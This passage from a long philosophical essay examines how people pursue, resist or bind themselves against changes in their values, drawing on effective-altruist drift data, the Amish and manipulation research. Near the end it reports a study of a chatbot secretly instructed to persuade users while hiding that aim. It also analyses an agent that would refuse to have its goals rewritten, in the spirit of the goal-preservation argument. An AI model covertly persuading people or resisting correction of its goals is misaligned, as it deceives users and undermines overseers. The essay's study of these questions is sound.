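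Callard rejects explanations that break aspiration into separate steps. A promised chocolate bar can explain why Jane sat through one opera, but not why she spent years learning to love opera. This objection is fair when applied to the chocolate bar, but less effective against Katsafanas's example of running. He wanted to enjoy running from the start, so a desire he already had covered the whole effort.

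He also denies that a reason with two inseparable parts must be a special kind of reason. A good tennis player wants opponents who might beat her, and she also wants to win. She could make the game harder by tying her shoelaces together, or win easily by playing against children, but neither would satisfy both wishes. Together, they give her a single, ordinary reason to seek strong opponents.

It is not unusual to act without fully understanding one's goal. Wolfson gives the example of ordering liver and onions for the first time. He doesn't know what he will get, but he has always liked trying new food.

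These objections make it doubtful that we need a new kind of reason to explain why Jane takes the class. They don't settle whether she ends up with a new value, and Katsafanas accepts that people sometimes aim to acquire one.

### Do aspirants want what they pursue?

Wolfson's other main complaint is that Callard's aspirants don't seem to like the things they pursue. Jane bribes herself, worries about her teacher's opinion and monitors her own progress. Callard admits that aspirants are more concerned with themselves than they should be. When someone who is trying to become kinder hurts a friend, disappointment at her own lapse may distract her from the friend's feelings. To Wolfson this sounds nothing like a growing interest, since people falling in love don't have to fight boredom. If Jane's enthusiasm faded, he would expect her to remind herself what drew her to music, or to decide that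 music wasn't for her.

He thinks Callard wrongly treats a partial understanding as none. She says aspirants have an inkling of the value they seek, but also that their ignorance runs "all the way down". If Jane has an inkling, she already has something to act on and doesn't need to borrow a reason from her later self.

The complaint is partly unfair. Callard also imagines a man whose first meals in Osaka spark an interest in food that his earlier values wouldn't have led him to expect, and he is attracted to what he pursues. In Gander and Wagner's surveys, the people keenest to become more spiritual were already spiritual, so presumably they were attracted to what they pursued too. Attraction can also go together with effort, as it does for the many people who love the violin but had to force themselves to practise. But Wolfson is right that the initial spark matters and that people don't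 choose it. Callard accepts that aspiration begins before the aspirant has control over it. What people come to value therefore depends a good deal on what they happen to come across.

Thomason is more sympathetic to Callard but doubts that people can easily tell aspiring from pretending. A woman who wants to like yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself she does. Her friends may not know either, especially since people feel pressure to be the sort of person who likes yoga. Bliss's law student, unsure whether she had lied to recruiters, may have been acquiring a new interest or just talking herself into a job.

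People can also acquire a value without aspiring to it. Thomason imagines exercising early because she has no other free time, then waking early on other days too, and becoming, without having set out to, a "morning person" who can say what is good about mornings. She suspects that philosophers, who tend to plan their lives deliberately, overestimate how often other people do. The German peace activists' slow move towards conservation fits her suspicion. No study in this area has counted how many changes in values began as aspirations.

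### Is it all for the sake of living well?

An internalist could offer a simpler explanation, that Jane's new value follows from an old one. Perhaps she has always strongly wanted to live well and suspects that loving music would be part of a good life. Her friends' obvious pleasure in music is evidence that she is missing something.

Whether this works depends on what "living well" means. If it means living well as Jane understands it now, the explanation covers only changes that fit her present ideas. Callard points out that some people see their indifference to music or art as part of being straightforward and unpretentious. Others choose not to have children and prize the freedom this gives them for work, friendship and travel. Such people have some reason to guard their values, because they would give up goods they know for one they can't yet judge. Yet some come to love music or become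 devoted parents, and their idea of a good life changes in the process.

If "living well" means living in whatever way is really best, the desire to live well is compatible with all of these changes, but it gives Jane no more reason to study music than to collect stamps or join a convent. She also needs a reason to choose music in particular, such as the piece that intrigued her or her trust in her friends' taste. Together, the desire and that reason probably explain why Jane takes the class, as well as many cases like hers.

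Explaining Jane's effort to love music by her wish to live well has two problems. First, it makes music sound like a means to a good life, and someone who listens only because music lovers live well doesn't yet love music. Second, if Jane succeeds, she will care about music for its own sake, which is a final goal she didn't have before, even though her wish to live well may explain why she started.

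Saying that Jane wanted to live well all along is true in a sense, but it also hides how much her standards may change. Callard contrasts the aspirant with someone who wants an entertaining evening but hasn't decided what to do. He knows why he is finishing his work early, and he can tell afterwards whether he got what he wanted. Jane, however, may end up judging her life by a standard she wouldn't accept today, which would mean changing her mind about what living well is.

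If Jane is serving a fixed desire to live well, she resembles Bostrom's agent that wants to become compassionate, and her openness may be a way of preserving that deeper goal. If her idea of living well is itself open to correction, it is much less clear what she is preserving. One test is whether she would stay in the class if she learned that loving music would make her life no better by her present standards. If she would leave, she is guided by her present idea of a good life, but not if she would stay because she still wants to know what her friends hear.

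## When do people bind themselves against a later change of values?

Callard's music student trusts the person she hopes to become over the person she is now. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who does the reverse. He will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind and asks her to.

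The young man foresees a change in his values, dislikes the prospect and gives up a fortune because of it. He makes sure that the peasants will get the land whether or not he still wants them to have it. Oddly, he does nothing to keep his ideals, though he could have avoided rich friends, for instance. People who worry about their later values can try to keep the values they have, or they can protect the things they care about from what they might later do.

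### Why Ulysses is different

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Like the nobleman, he took away some of his own later freedom, but he didn't expect his values to change. He was guarding against a short spell of temptation, after which he would still want to get home and would be glad he had been tied up. The nobleman at fifty may be calm and well informed and still resent being bound, and he may resent it for the rest of his life.

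Parfit distinguishes the cases by whether something clouds the person's judgement. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can refuse when he begs for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. Extreme pain or stress could do the same. But most people believe that someone who is thinking clearly can release others from promises they made to him.

### Can the older man release his wife?

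Suppose the nobleman loses his ideals in middle age and tells his wife he releases her from her promise. On the ordinary view, she is free to give him back the land, since he is the man she made the promise to and he is of sound mind.

Parfit describes a view on which the wife is still bound by her promise. On this view, a person's identity over time consists largely in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which vary in strength. We could divide a life into successive selves where these connections weaken, much as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. The wife may feel that the young socialist she married no longer exists. If so, the cynical man who now wants the land can't release her, because she made her promise to someone else. It would be like a promise she had made to a friend, now dead, to look after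 his children.

Parfit says only that this view becomes more plausible if identity is a matter of degree. The view also implies that a later self who is enough like another person may owe nothing on promises his earlier self made. So the nobleman couldn't have protected the land just by vowing to give it away, which is why he needs the document and his wife. And if the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man has given away a stranger's estate. A defender could reply that the peasants have a better claim to the land than either of them. But then the young man's wishes should prevail because his cause is just, and it no longer matters that he came first.

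Pettigrew, who would weigh the two selves against each other, modelled Fernando's pension gift on this example. In a 2018 manuscript of Pettigrew's book, the retired Fernando would rather give the money to his children than to charity. It is much less obvious that the younger Fernando should get his way in this version than in the one with the portraits.

### Value drift among effective altruists

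Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can, and many give away at least a tenth of their income. They call what the nobleman feared "value drift", and some have tried to measure it.

Joey Savoie (2018), in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, counted 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement and kept in touch with. Sixteen had been giving about half their income or making a comparable commitment, and nine still were five years later. The other 22 had been giving about a tenth or the equivalent, and eight still were. Savoie talked to many of those who had cut back, and most had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. The change often came with a first job, a move, marriage or children, though there was no single cause.

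These people were acquaintances of one man, who relied on his own impression of how committed they had been. In *More empirical data on value drift*, Benjamin Todd (2020) gathered several other estimates, most of them lower.

| Group | People | Years | Share who dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 | 18% |
| Everyone at a 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 | 14% |
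| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 | 4% |
| People who made the career changes that Todd's organisation rated highest | about 27 | about 2 | 0% |
| Respondents to a 2014 survey of the movement | about 1,500 | 4 | about 40% |

Part of the gap exists because Savoie counted people who had only cut back. By his rough recollection, about three-quarters of those who left his most committed group had dropped to giving a tenth.

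None of the samples in the table is strong. Todd's team went through the retreat's list of names and judged who was still involved, with some help from their own records. The survey figure comes from comparing the number of respondents in 2014 with the 885 respondents in 2018 who said they had joined by 2014, so it counts anyone who skipped the later survey as having left. Todd guessed that about 10% of the most committed and socially connected members would reduce their involvement over five years, compared with 40% of those who had taken a giving pledge but were otherwise hardly involved. He made that guess when most members were under 35 and before the movement had been through a major public scandal.

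People leave other causes at similar or higher rates. *Retention in EA* lists five-year drop-out rates of 14% to 26% for vegetarians, 15% to 51% for civil-rights activists who signed up for Freedom Summer, and 54% for highly involved members of a Baptist megachurch's youth ministry. The last figure may include young people who still went to church but did less there.

People can leave a movement without changing their values, and Todd deliberately measured only whether they had left. Denise Melchin, replying to Savoie, pointed out that someone who moves to a new city may contribute less because she knows fewer people to work with there. After Melchin had a baby, other effective altruists kept assuming that she no longer cared about having a large impact, but nobody asked the father whether he wanted to stay at home. Darius Meissner's *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle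 drift* uses "lifestyle drift" for changes in circumstances that make it harder to act on one's values. Some people may also have joined mainly for the company, and their leaving would be weak evidence of a change in values.

Interviews can reveal more about why people's values drift. Jurczyk (2019), in *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, interviewed 18 members, most of whom reported no significant drift. Those who reported it often mentioned losing touch with the community, competing values or burnout. Jurczyk warns that her volunteers were more involved than the average member, so they were probably less likely to have drifted.

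### Promising a tenth of one's income

Giving What We Can, a charity that developed within the movement, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income for life. Its article *How permanent is a giving pledge?* compares this to marriage, in which people arrange their lives to make it hard to back out. But the pledge has no legal force, so it resembles the nobleman's speech to his wife more than his legal document. Members can withdraw by filling in a form, according to the charity's *Is a giving pledge legally binding?*

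Only about 30% of pledgers record any donations five years after signing, according to Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation*. In the full report, Giving What We Can fits the decline with a formula that amounts to

*P*(*t*) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*,

where *P*(*t*) is the share of people recording donations *t* years after they pledge. The share is 59% in the first year, 44% a year later, 36% the year after that and 29% after five years, and then it hardly falls any further.

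Adults' values mostly change slowly, over decades, but this curve drops fastest at the start, and four in ten pledgers record no donations even in their first year. The early drop therefore seems to reflect people who never started giving or who dislike paperwork more than it reflects fading ideals. Members don't have to record their gifts, and some say they have given for years without doing so. However, when Giving What We Can surveyed people who record no donations, it found no meaningful sign that most of them still give. The 28% at which the curve levels off may even be too high, because the records can include recurring donations that people have since stopped making.

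Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports higher attrition than before, but finds that pledgers who stay give more over time. People who took a temporary trial pledge before the full one are much more likely to stay. The trial probably screens out people who would have quit anyway, so it may not strengthen anyone's commitment.

### Advice for staying committed

Savoie recommends stronger measures than a promise. One is a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, which is the nearest modern equivalent of the nobleman's document. He also suggests having an employer send part of one's salary directly to charity, and choosing qualifications that are less useful elsewhere, such as a degree in development economics instead of economics. Jurczyk's results support staying active in the community, which protects the values themselves.

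How much of this is worth doing depends on the drop-out rate. Suppose a woman has $10,000 to give and expects that in five years better research would let it do 50% more good. If she keeps it in a savings account, waiting makes sense only if she is more than two-thirds likely to still want to give it then. In Savoie's group, 17 of 38 people (45%) kept up their commitment, and at that rate she should give now. If she is among the most committed members and trusts Todd's 10% drop-out figure, she should wait. A donor-advised fund would let her wait safely in either case, as long as she never needs the money herself.

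Savoie compares these precautions to keeping only healthy food in the house. But a dieter who reaches for ice cream still wants to lose weight, so he has the same problem as Ulysses. A donor who has stopped caring about strangers isn't being weak when she spends her money on a bigger house. Melchin distinguishes people who still care but find it hard to act from people who no longer care. The first group needs help, while the second would have to be held to something they now reject. An automatic donation can serve both purposes, so setting one up doesn't show which danger the donor had in mind.

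### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America known for travelling by horse and buggy, go much further to protect a whole way of life. They decide in their late teens or early adulthood whether to join the church. Greksa and Korbin (2002) explain in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* that the community regards joining as a decision for life. People who never join see less of their families, but those who join and then leave face excommunication and shunning, which often cut them off completely. A young woman who joins is therefore knowingly making it much harder for herself to leave later.

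Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that there are 421,200 Amish and that at least 85% of their children join as young adults. In an interview with Penn State, the researcher Cory Anderson, who studied records on more than 263,000 Amish people, also put the share who remain at about 85%. He found only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years.

In the Ohio settlement that Greksa and Korbin studied, about 30% of people born between 1928 and 1937 left the Amish, compared with 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. Over the same period, many men gave up farming for jobs in factories and on building sites, where some worked alongside outsiders. The church had once treated factory work as grounds for excommunication. Allowing it let families stay near relatives when farmland ran short, so giving up a rule about how to live by their values may have helped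 the Amish keep more of those values.

Stricter Amish groups keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that retention in Ohio in 2005 was 97% in the very conservative Andy Weaver group, 86% in the Old Order and 60% in the more relaxed New Order. Strictness may produce stronger conviction, or it may just make leaving more painful.

These figures mostly show how many young people accept a lifelong commitment, and are little evidence of whether it preserves anyone's values. Greksa and Korbin could not separate people who left before joining from those who left afterwards. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* reports that a few members leave after baptism, at rates that vary between communities. A woman who lost her faith years ago may stay because she cannot face losing her sisters as well. Her parents also shaped the values with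 which she chose to join. For them, the arrangement protects their own values against change in somebody else, whereas the nobleman was guarding against change in himself.

### Which values do people bind themselves to?

There seem to be no surveys of how many people bind themselves against a change in their values. The practice is probably uncommon, since people tend not to foresee the changes they would dislike. Jurczyk (2020), in *A qualitative analysis of value drift in EA*, found that even effective altruists, who discuss the danger openly, thought drift most likely in humanity at large, less likely in their own movement and least likely in themselves. About 900 people took the 10% pledge in 2024, but many may have wanted to influence others or keep themselves from forgetting, without thinking about a change in values.

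The nobleman, the donors and the Amish bind themselves to moral or religious commitments that require sacrifice. They expect comfort, money or the company they keep to weaken these commitments. People seem unlikely to bind themselves in the same way to keep loving jazz or to stay ambitious. This fits the finding that people see moral decline as a greater threat to who they are than other changes. But people who write about altruism and religion will naturally describe this kind of binding, and other people may quietly protect different values, such as independence.

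Binding can have drawbacks even for someone whose values never change. The EA Forum's *Donation pledge* notes that a pledger may lose income, need savings to take a career risk, or want to support work outside registered charities. Savoie's advice to take a narrower degree has a similar drawback, because it closes off jobs in which a person might have done more good.

### What if the later self knows more?

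Suppose the nobleman runs the estates for twenty years before the transfer takes effect, and finds that villagers with small plots soon lose them to moneylenders. He now wants to keep the land and use the rents to pay for schools and a village bank. He still has his ideals and has learned something about how to serve them, and perhaps also about what is worth wanting. But the document binds him just as firmly as if he had become greedy. Parfit's example makes the young man's precautions look wise partly because the older man in it is cynical.

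The nobleman's safeguard against this was his wife's power to consent. She would have known him at both ages and could have judged whether he had discovered something or just wanted to be rich. He gave up that safeguard by making her promise never to consent. He could instead have asked her to refuse unless he persuaded her that the peasants would be worse off with the land.

Donor-advised funds leave room for learning in a similar way, since donors can't take the money back but can still recommend which charity receives it. Savoie likewise doesn't count switching causes as drift. Such arrangements hold a person to a broad goal but let her change how she pursues it. They are less useful if she changes her mind about the goal itself for good reasons. A woman nursing her father through a long illness may conclude that she has given too much to strangers and too little to her family, but she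 can't spend the fund on his care. Someone who thinks she might change her mind can make a shorter commitment, such as a trial pledge, and decide again when it ends.

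## Does it matter to people how their values are changed?

Ruth and Joan each gave a tenth of their income to strangers abroad for twenty years. At fifty, both care more about their families and less about strangers. Ruth nursed her father through a long illness, argued with friends about what she owed to whom, and slowly changed her mind. Joan listened to a relaxation app every night. The app's maker, which also sold family insurance, had hidden faint messages in the soundtrack that trained her to feel warm at the thought of relatives and uneasy at the thought of strangers. The two women now have the same priorities, and both approve of them.

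Someone who would accept Ruth's change but refuse Joan's is source-sensitive. Whether she accepts a change in her values depends on how it comes about as well as what it leads to. If many people are like this, the same person may welcome a change that comes about one way and resist it if it comes about another way.

### Is it enough to approve of one's values now?

Frankfurt thought that the history of a person's motives makes no difference to whether the person acts freely or is responsible. In *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, the philosopher Taylor Cyr quotes a passage in which Frankfurt holds people responsible for acting on motives they identify with, and calls the causes of that identification "irrelevant". Joan identifies with her love of her family as fully as Ruth does, so on Frankfurt's view she acts just as freely when she cancels her donations.

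This has some appeal, because Joan can explain her priorities, act on them and answer criticism. But conditioning can shape what a person approves of as well as what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the resulting regress. If conditioning may have distorted Joan's approval of her desires as much as the desires themselves, she seems to need a further judgement to justify her approval, and then another to justify that judgement.

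The philosopher Alfred Mele objects to Frankfurt's view with an example that Cyr also quotes. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years. Their dean wants more publications, so he secretly hires psychologists to work out Ann's values and brainwashers to install them in Beth and erase any that compete. Beth now works late as gladly as Ann does. Mele thinks Ann works freely and Beth does not. Since their values now match, the difference must lie in how they got them.

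John Christman also thinks that history matters, but he gives the person's own attitude a larger role. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, proposed three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full:

- The person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
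- Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Ruth seems to meet these conditions. Joan never heard the messages, and if she had, she would presumably have deleted the app. But a woman who bought the same soundtrack because she wanted to care more about her family could meet the conditions. Christman accepts this kind of result, because he sees no reason to call someone less autonomous if she autonomously wants her choices formed in a bizarre way.

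It is harder to say when we should ask Joan Christman's question. If we ask her now, she may say she is glad of the change, because strong enough conditioning can make people stand by their new desires even after learning where those desires came from. Christman raises this problem for a rival theory. If we instead ask her as she was at thirty, she will object to the soundtrack, but Ruth at thirty might have objected just as strongly to anything that would make her care less about strangers. To find out whether it matters to them how their values change, we would have to ask about each way of arriving at the same new values.

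### Nobody chooses their upbringing

Mele and Christman both have to explain which histories undermine a value, since nobody chooses the parents, schools and accidents that form their first values. Cyr uses this fact to argue against historical theories of responsibility. In his example, a small boy called Tony is kind to his sister, and we give him a little credit even though he did nothing to form his character. Another boy, Anton, does the same thing just after a manipulator has given him exactly Tony's values. Cyr sees no basis for crediting Tony and not Anton. He concludes that Beth is also responsible for what she does after the brainwashing, but only slightly, like a child acting on values he never chose.

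One might reply that Beth lost values she had worked on for years, while Tony had none to lose. Cyr answers with cases that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly collected. Some people turn from partying to hard work and attribute the change to age. Others start to value parenthood as soon as an unwanted child arrives, or find or lose a religion after extreme loneliness and pain. Like Beth, these people didn't reason their way to their new values, yet we still hold them responsible for acting on them.

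Cyr's argument may succeed for responsibility, but it can still matter to people how their values are changed. Joan can be responsible for cancelling her donations and still have a complaint against the company. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that the way people acquire values is largely irrelevant to responsibility, but accepts that manipulators clearly wrong their victims. The reply about Beth's lost values also becomes somewhat more convincing when the question is whether people guard their values, because a child has no settled values to protect from his upbringing.

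Most people seem to think that manipulation reduces responsibility. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments in which people judged chains of events that ended in a death. In one story, a tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he does. Participants reduced the manipulated person's responsibility most when the manipulator bypassed his normal thinking, as the tourist did. In other experiments, participants judged a woman called Sally. When psychologists had turned her from kind to cruel, 58% denied that she was responsible for her later acts, compared with 3% when nobody had interfered. About a third still held her responsible after the manipulation, so Frankfurt's view has some popular support.

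### Can the person stop or redirect the change?

The researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change by how the change happens, without first asking whether the new value is good. In her examples, everyone comes to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively, much like Callard's music student. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. (Whether real religious groups can do anything like this is disputed.) Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so.

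Finley's case is less clear. A video site keeps recommending clips about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed its recommendation system largely to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann thinks the change has both legitimate and illegitimate features.

With Ammann's test, we can often check whether someone had a way out without guessing what they would have said about a process they never noticed. But the test also counts against some changes that people knowingly choose. A commenter on her proposal compared these to crossing a rope bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A couple may freely decide to have a child, for example, but can't call off the process when they notice their priorities shifting. Ammann grants that her test would rule out some good changes, such as pressing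 a button that made everyone peaceful. She thinks that giving it up would risk something much worse, and she offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a full account of legitimacy.

### A pill or a video game

Philosophers' examples show what follows from a theory, but not how many people care about the way values are changed. To find out, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, asked 293 Americans to imagine a 13-year-old who bullies another pupil. The school offers the bully a four-week programme to increase empathy. Some participants read that the programme involved a daily pill, and others that it involved a daily video game. The description said that the pill was based on the natural hormone oxytocin, to make it sound as harmless as possible, and presented both programmes as equally safe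 and effective. Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Points by which the game beat the pill | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The bully taking part | 42 | 1.38 |
| Requiring the bully to take part | 45 | 1.39 |
| Requiring it of children at risk of becoming bullies | 27 | 0.84 |
| Requiring it of all children | 43 | 1.33 |
| Benefit to society of requiring it of everyone | 31 | 0.82 |
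| Willingness to take part oneself | 39 | 1.13 |

These are very large differences for an experiment of this kind. The last row is the most relevant here, because it concerns a change in oneself and doesn't involve giving drugs to a child. Whose child it was mattered much less. Participants were about 13 points more willing to require the pill for someone else's child than for their own, and there was no clear difference for the game.

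When participants explained their answers, about a third of their 202 objections were that drugs are the wrong way to deal with behaviour, 18% were that the programme was superficial, and 8% were about safety. Participants raised all three more often against the pill. Specker and colleagues think people wanted the bully to learn why bullying is wrong, not just to stop.

It isn't clear how much of this is source sensitivity. A participant who worried about side effects, or thought the bully would relapse when the pills ran out, expected a worse result regardless of the description. The objection that drugs are artificial is about the method itself, but it may reflect a general dislike of pills. A video game that raises empathy in a month might also work without the player noticing, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare learning with conditioning. It would help to compare a game that uses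 hidden conditioning with a pill that an adult chooses after reading exactly what it does.

Other research suggests that people care about the means. *Bottom Up Ethics* reports experiments by Fitz and colleagues in which people preferred an enhancer that supported a person's effort to one that replaced it. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas, 2013) points out that people in the survey by Riis and colleagues were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. Yet most of Hannikainen and colleagues' participants wanted to become more empathetic. The two groups answered different questions, but together their answers suggest that many people would like more empathy and don't want to get it from a pill.

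### Being told what to think

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom become motivated to restore it. He called this motivation reactance. *Don't touch that dial* illustrates it with a brother who is looking forward to a quiet evening at home. When he hears that his sister may take the family car, he suddenly wants to go for a drive.

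Researchers usually test this by giving people the same advice in different words. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* explains that some participants read that they "must" or "have to" do something, while others read that they "could" do it or might "consider" it. Participants then rate their anger and say whether their thoughts about the message were negative. They also rate statements such as "The message tried to manipulate me", so that researchers can check whether the wording felt threatening. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 people, used the same statement.

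*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that threatening language increased reactance, but the correlation was 0.20, which means it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in reactance. Angrier people were also less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23). Stressing the gains from acting rather than the losses from not acting made no significant difference to reactance. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled health studies with 10,658 participants and found that the results varied a good deal, partly with participants' age and gender.

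Reactance makes people sensitive to how someone tries to change them, but it is an odd way of guarding values. The sibling didn't want to drive until he thought he might not be able to, so he is protecting an option rather than something he already cared about. A man who planned to eat less sugar may resist when a doctor orders him to, and end up further from his own goal. Most of these experiments also measured reactions to a single health message, so we can learn little from them about how people respond to years of pressure on their values.

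Reactance also depends on noticing the pressure. Nobody told Joan that she must love her family more, so she had nothing to react against.

### Knowing who is persuading, and why

If people care about covert influence, telling them about it should make them harder to persuade. Experimenters have tested this with AI-written arguments by disclosing either that an AI wrote them or what the AI was trying to do.

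Earlier results on AI labels were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments to be less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when they were labelled as human-written. But an argument's effect on people can differ from how persuasive they judge it to be. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

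On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. It rose by practically the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. The researchers had chosen policies on which few people have firm views.

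Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its hidden instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent label throughout the conversation identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the label and read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, including the one to conceal its goal.

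| What participants learned | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That they were talking to an AI | 13.1 |
| That, and the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Learning about the chatbot's purpose cut the effect by half (0.25 standard deviations). Participants who had read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label, so they weren't just ending the conversation early.

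People therefore seem to care more about a persuader's aims than about what kind of thing it is. Yet participants who had read that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and hide that it was doing so, moved 6.3 points toward its position. This may have been reasonable, since the chatbot was giving them facts. The disclosure combined the chatbot's aim with its instruction to hide that aim, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which of these put people off. They also picked policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and a view about a policy is easier to change than a value.

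### Advertising, therapy and drugs

Advertising often works by association, and people rarely examine how an advert affects them. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal "snack" messages at him about once a day. Carl can always resist the urge they cause, but gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating those snacks depends on whether the urge came from the messages or from his own stomach.

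Carl could still reasonably want the messages to stop. The main difference between them and a billboard for crisps is that Carl can see the billboard and knows what it is for, so he has a chance to discount it. Neither the messages nor the billboard is likely to change his values, but years of adverts for expensive cars and watches might. Bardi and Goodwin's account of priming suggests how, since each advert briefly brings status to mind and no single one seems worth resisting. Someone could accept each advert she sees and still object to their combined effect on her.

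A psychotherapist also tries to change how people feel and what they want, sometimes by means the patient doesn't fully understand. Most people accept this because the patient asked for help, knows roughly what it is for and can leave. Christman adds that if someone needs therapy before she can reflect on her motives at all, therapy makes autonomy possible for her. The same methods would be objectionable if a therapist quietly used them to talk a patient out of her religion.

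Drugs are a harder case for the view that Joan's conditioning was wrong because it bypassed her reasoning. An antidepressant also bypasses reasoning, and it can change what a patient cares about by restoring her interest in friends or work. Yet few people would call that a violation if she chose the drug and can stop taking it. What she agreed to matters too. If a pill for the legal-aid lawyer's nerves also made her care less about her clients, she would have consented to the pill but not to that change. And if it stopped her from caring that she had changed, being free to stop taking it wouldn't help her.

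### Propaganda for a true conclusion

Suppose a government makes a film to reduce prejudice against a minority. The film uses sinister music, faked interviews and a tearful child, and many viewers come to care more about fairness. Their values have improved, but should they mind how the change came about?

One reason to mind is that the film's methods would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion. With different faces and the same music, it could have made the viewers more prejudiced. They hold the right value only because the filmmakers happened to favor it. Ruth, by contrast, changed at least partly in response to reasons. If nursing her father had seemed pointless, or her friends had found a good answer to her doubts, she would probably have gone on giving to strangers. This gives her some ground for trusting the values she ended up with.

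Distrust of persuaders can also lead people to reject good arguments. The British participants who knew the chatbot's purpose talked to the same chatbot as everyone else, and it had the same instructions to use facts and evidence. If its arguments were sound, some of these participants rejected a good case because of its source. Similarly, a viewer who discovers that the film's interviews were faked might give up her concern for fairness when she rejects the film. She would do better to ask whether she can find honest reasons for that concern, though the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can also invent reasons for views they never held.

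### Would the route matter if the result were certain?

Much of this behaviour would make sense even for someone who cares only about results. Recall the agent whose only final goal is to save lives, and which expects to save 100 if it keeps that goal. Suppose it could either change its goal through years of inquiry, after which it is sure to save 105 lives, or let a stranger rewrite the goal overnight. It thinks the rewrite is equally likely to leave it saving 105 lives or 10, an average of 57.5. The agent would choose the inquiry and refuse the rewrite, and to an observer it would look source-sensitive. But it uses the route only as evidence about the result, so it would have no preference between them if someone proved to it that the rewrite would also lead to 105 lives.

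An agent could also have a final goal about how its values change, such as never having them changed by deception. The argument for goal preservation gives no reason to expect such a goal, because its only assumption is that the agent ranks futures by its existing goals.

People may be different, but these experiments can't show it. Specker and colleagues told participants that the pill and the game were equally safe and effective, and many evidently didn't believe it. The people who discounted the chatbot may have suspected it of leaving out inconvenient facts. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study changes whose results participants already know. They could tell Joan about the soundtrack after she has spent a year examining her priorities and found that she agrees with them. She would probably be furious with the company, but that alone wouldn't show that she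 minds having the value. It would be stronger evidence if she paid to have the conditioning undone and then tried to work out again what she owes to whom, knowing that she might arrive at the same priorities.

Ruth at thirty also tests the goal-preservation argument. By the values she held then, her years at her father's bedside were as bad as Joan's soundtrack, because strangers lost the same donations in both cases. An agent guarding those values would have had equal reason to avoid both, and might have hired a nurse to care for her father instead. If the young Ruth would have refused the soundtrack but accepted that caring for her father might change her, she was guarding the way she arrived at her values and was willing to give up the values themselves.

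## Do religious converts and people who leave a faith seek the change?

When a woman joins an unfamiliar religion, her new congregation may think she reasoned her way to different priorities, as Ruth did, while her parents may think she was conditioned into them, as Joan was by an app. So many people change religion that both kinds of case should be easy to find if they exist.

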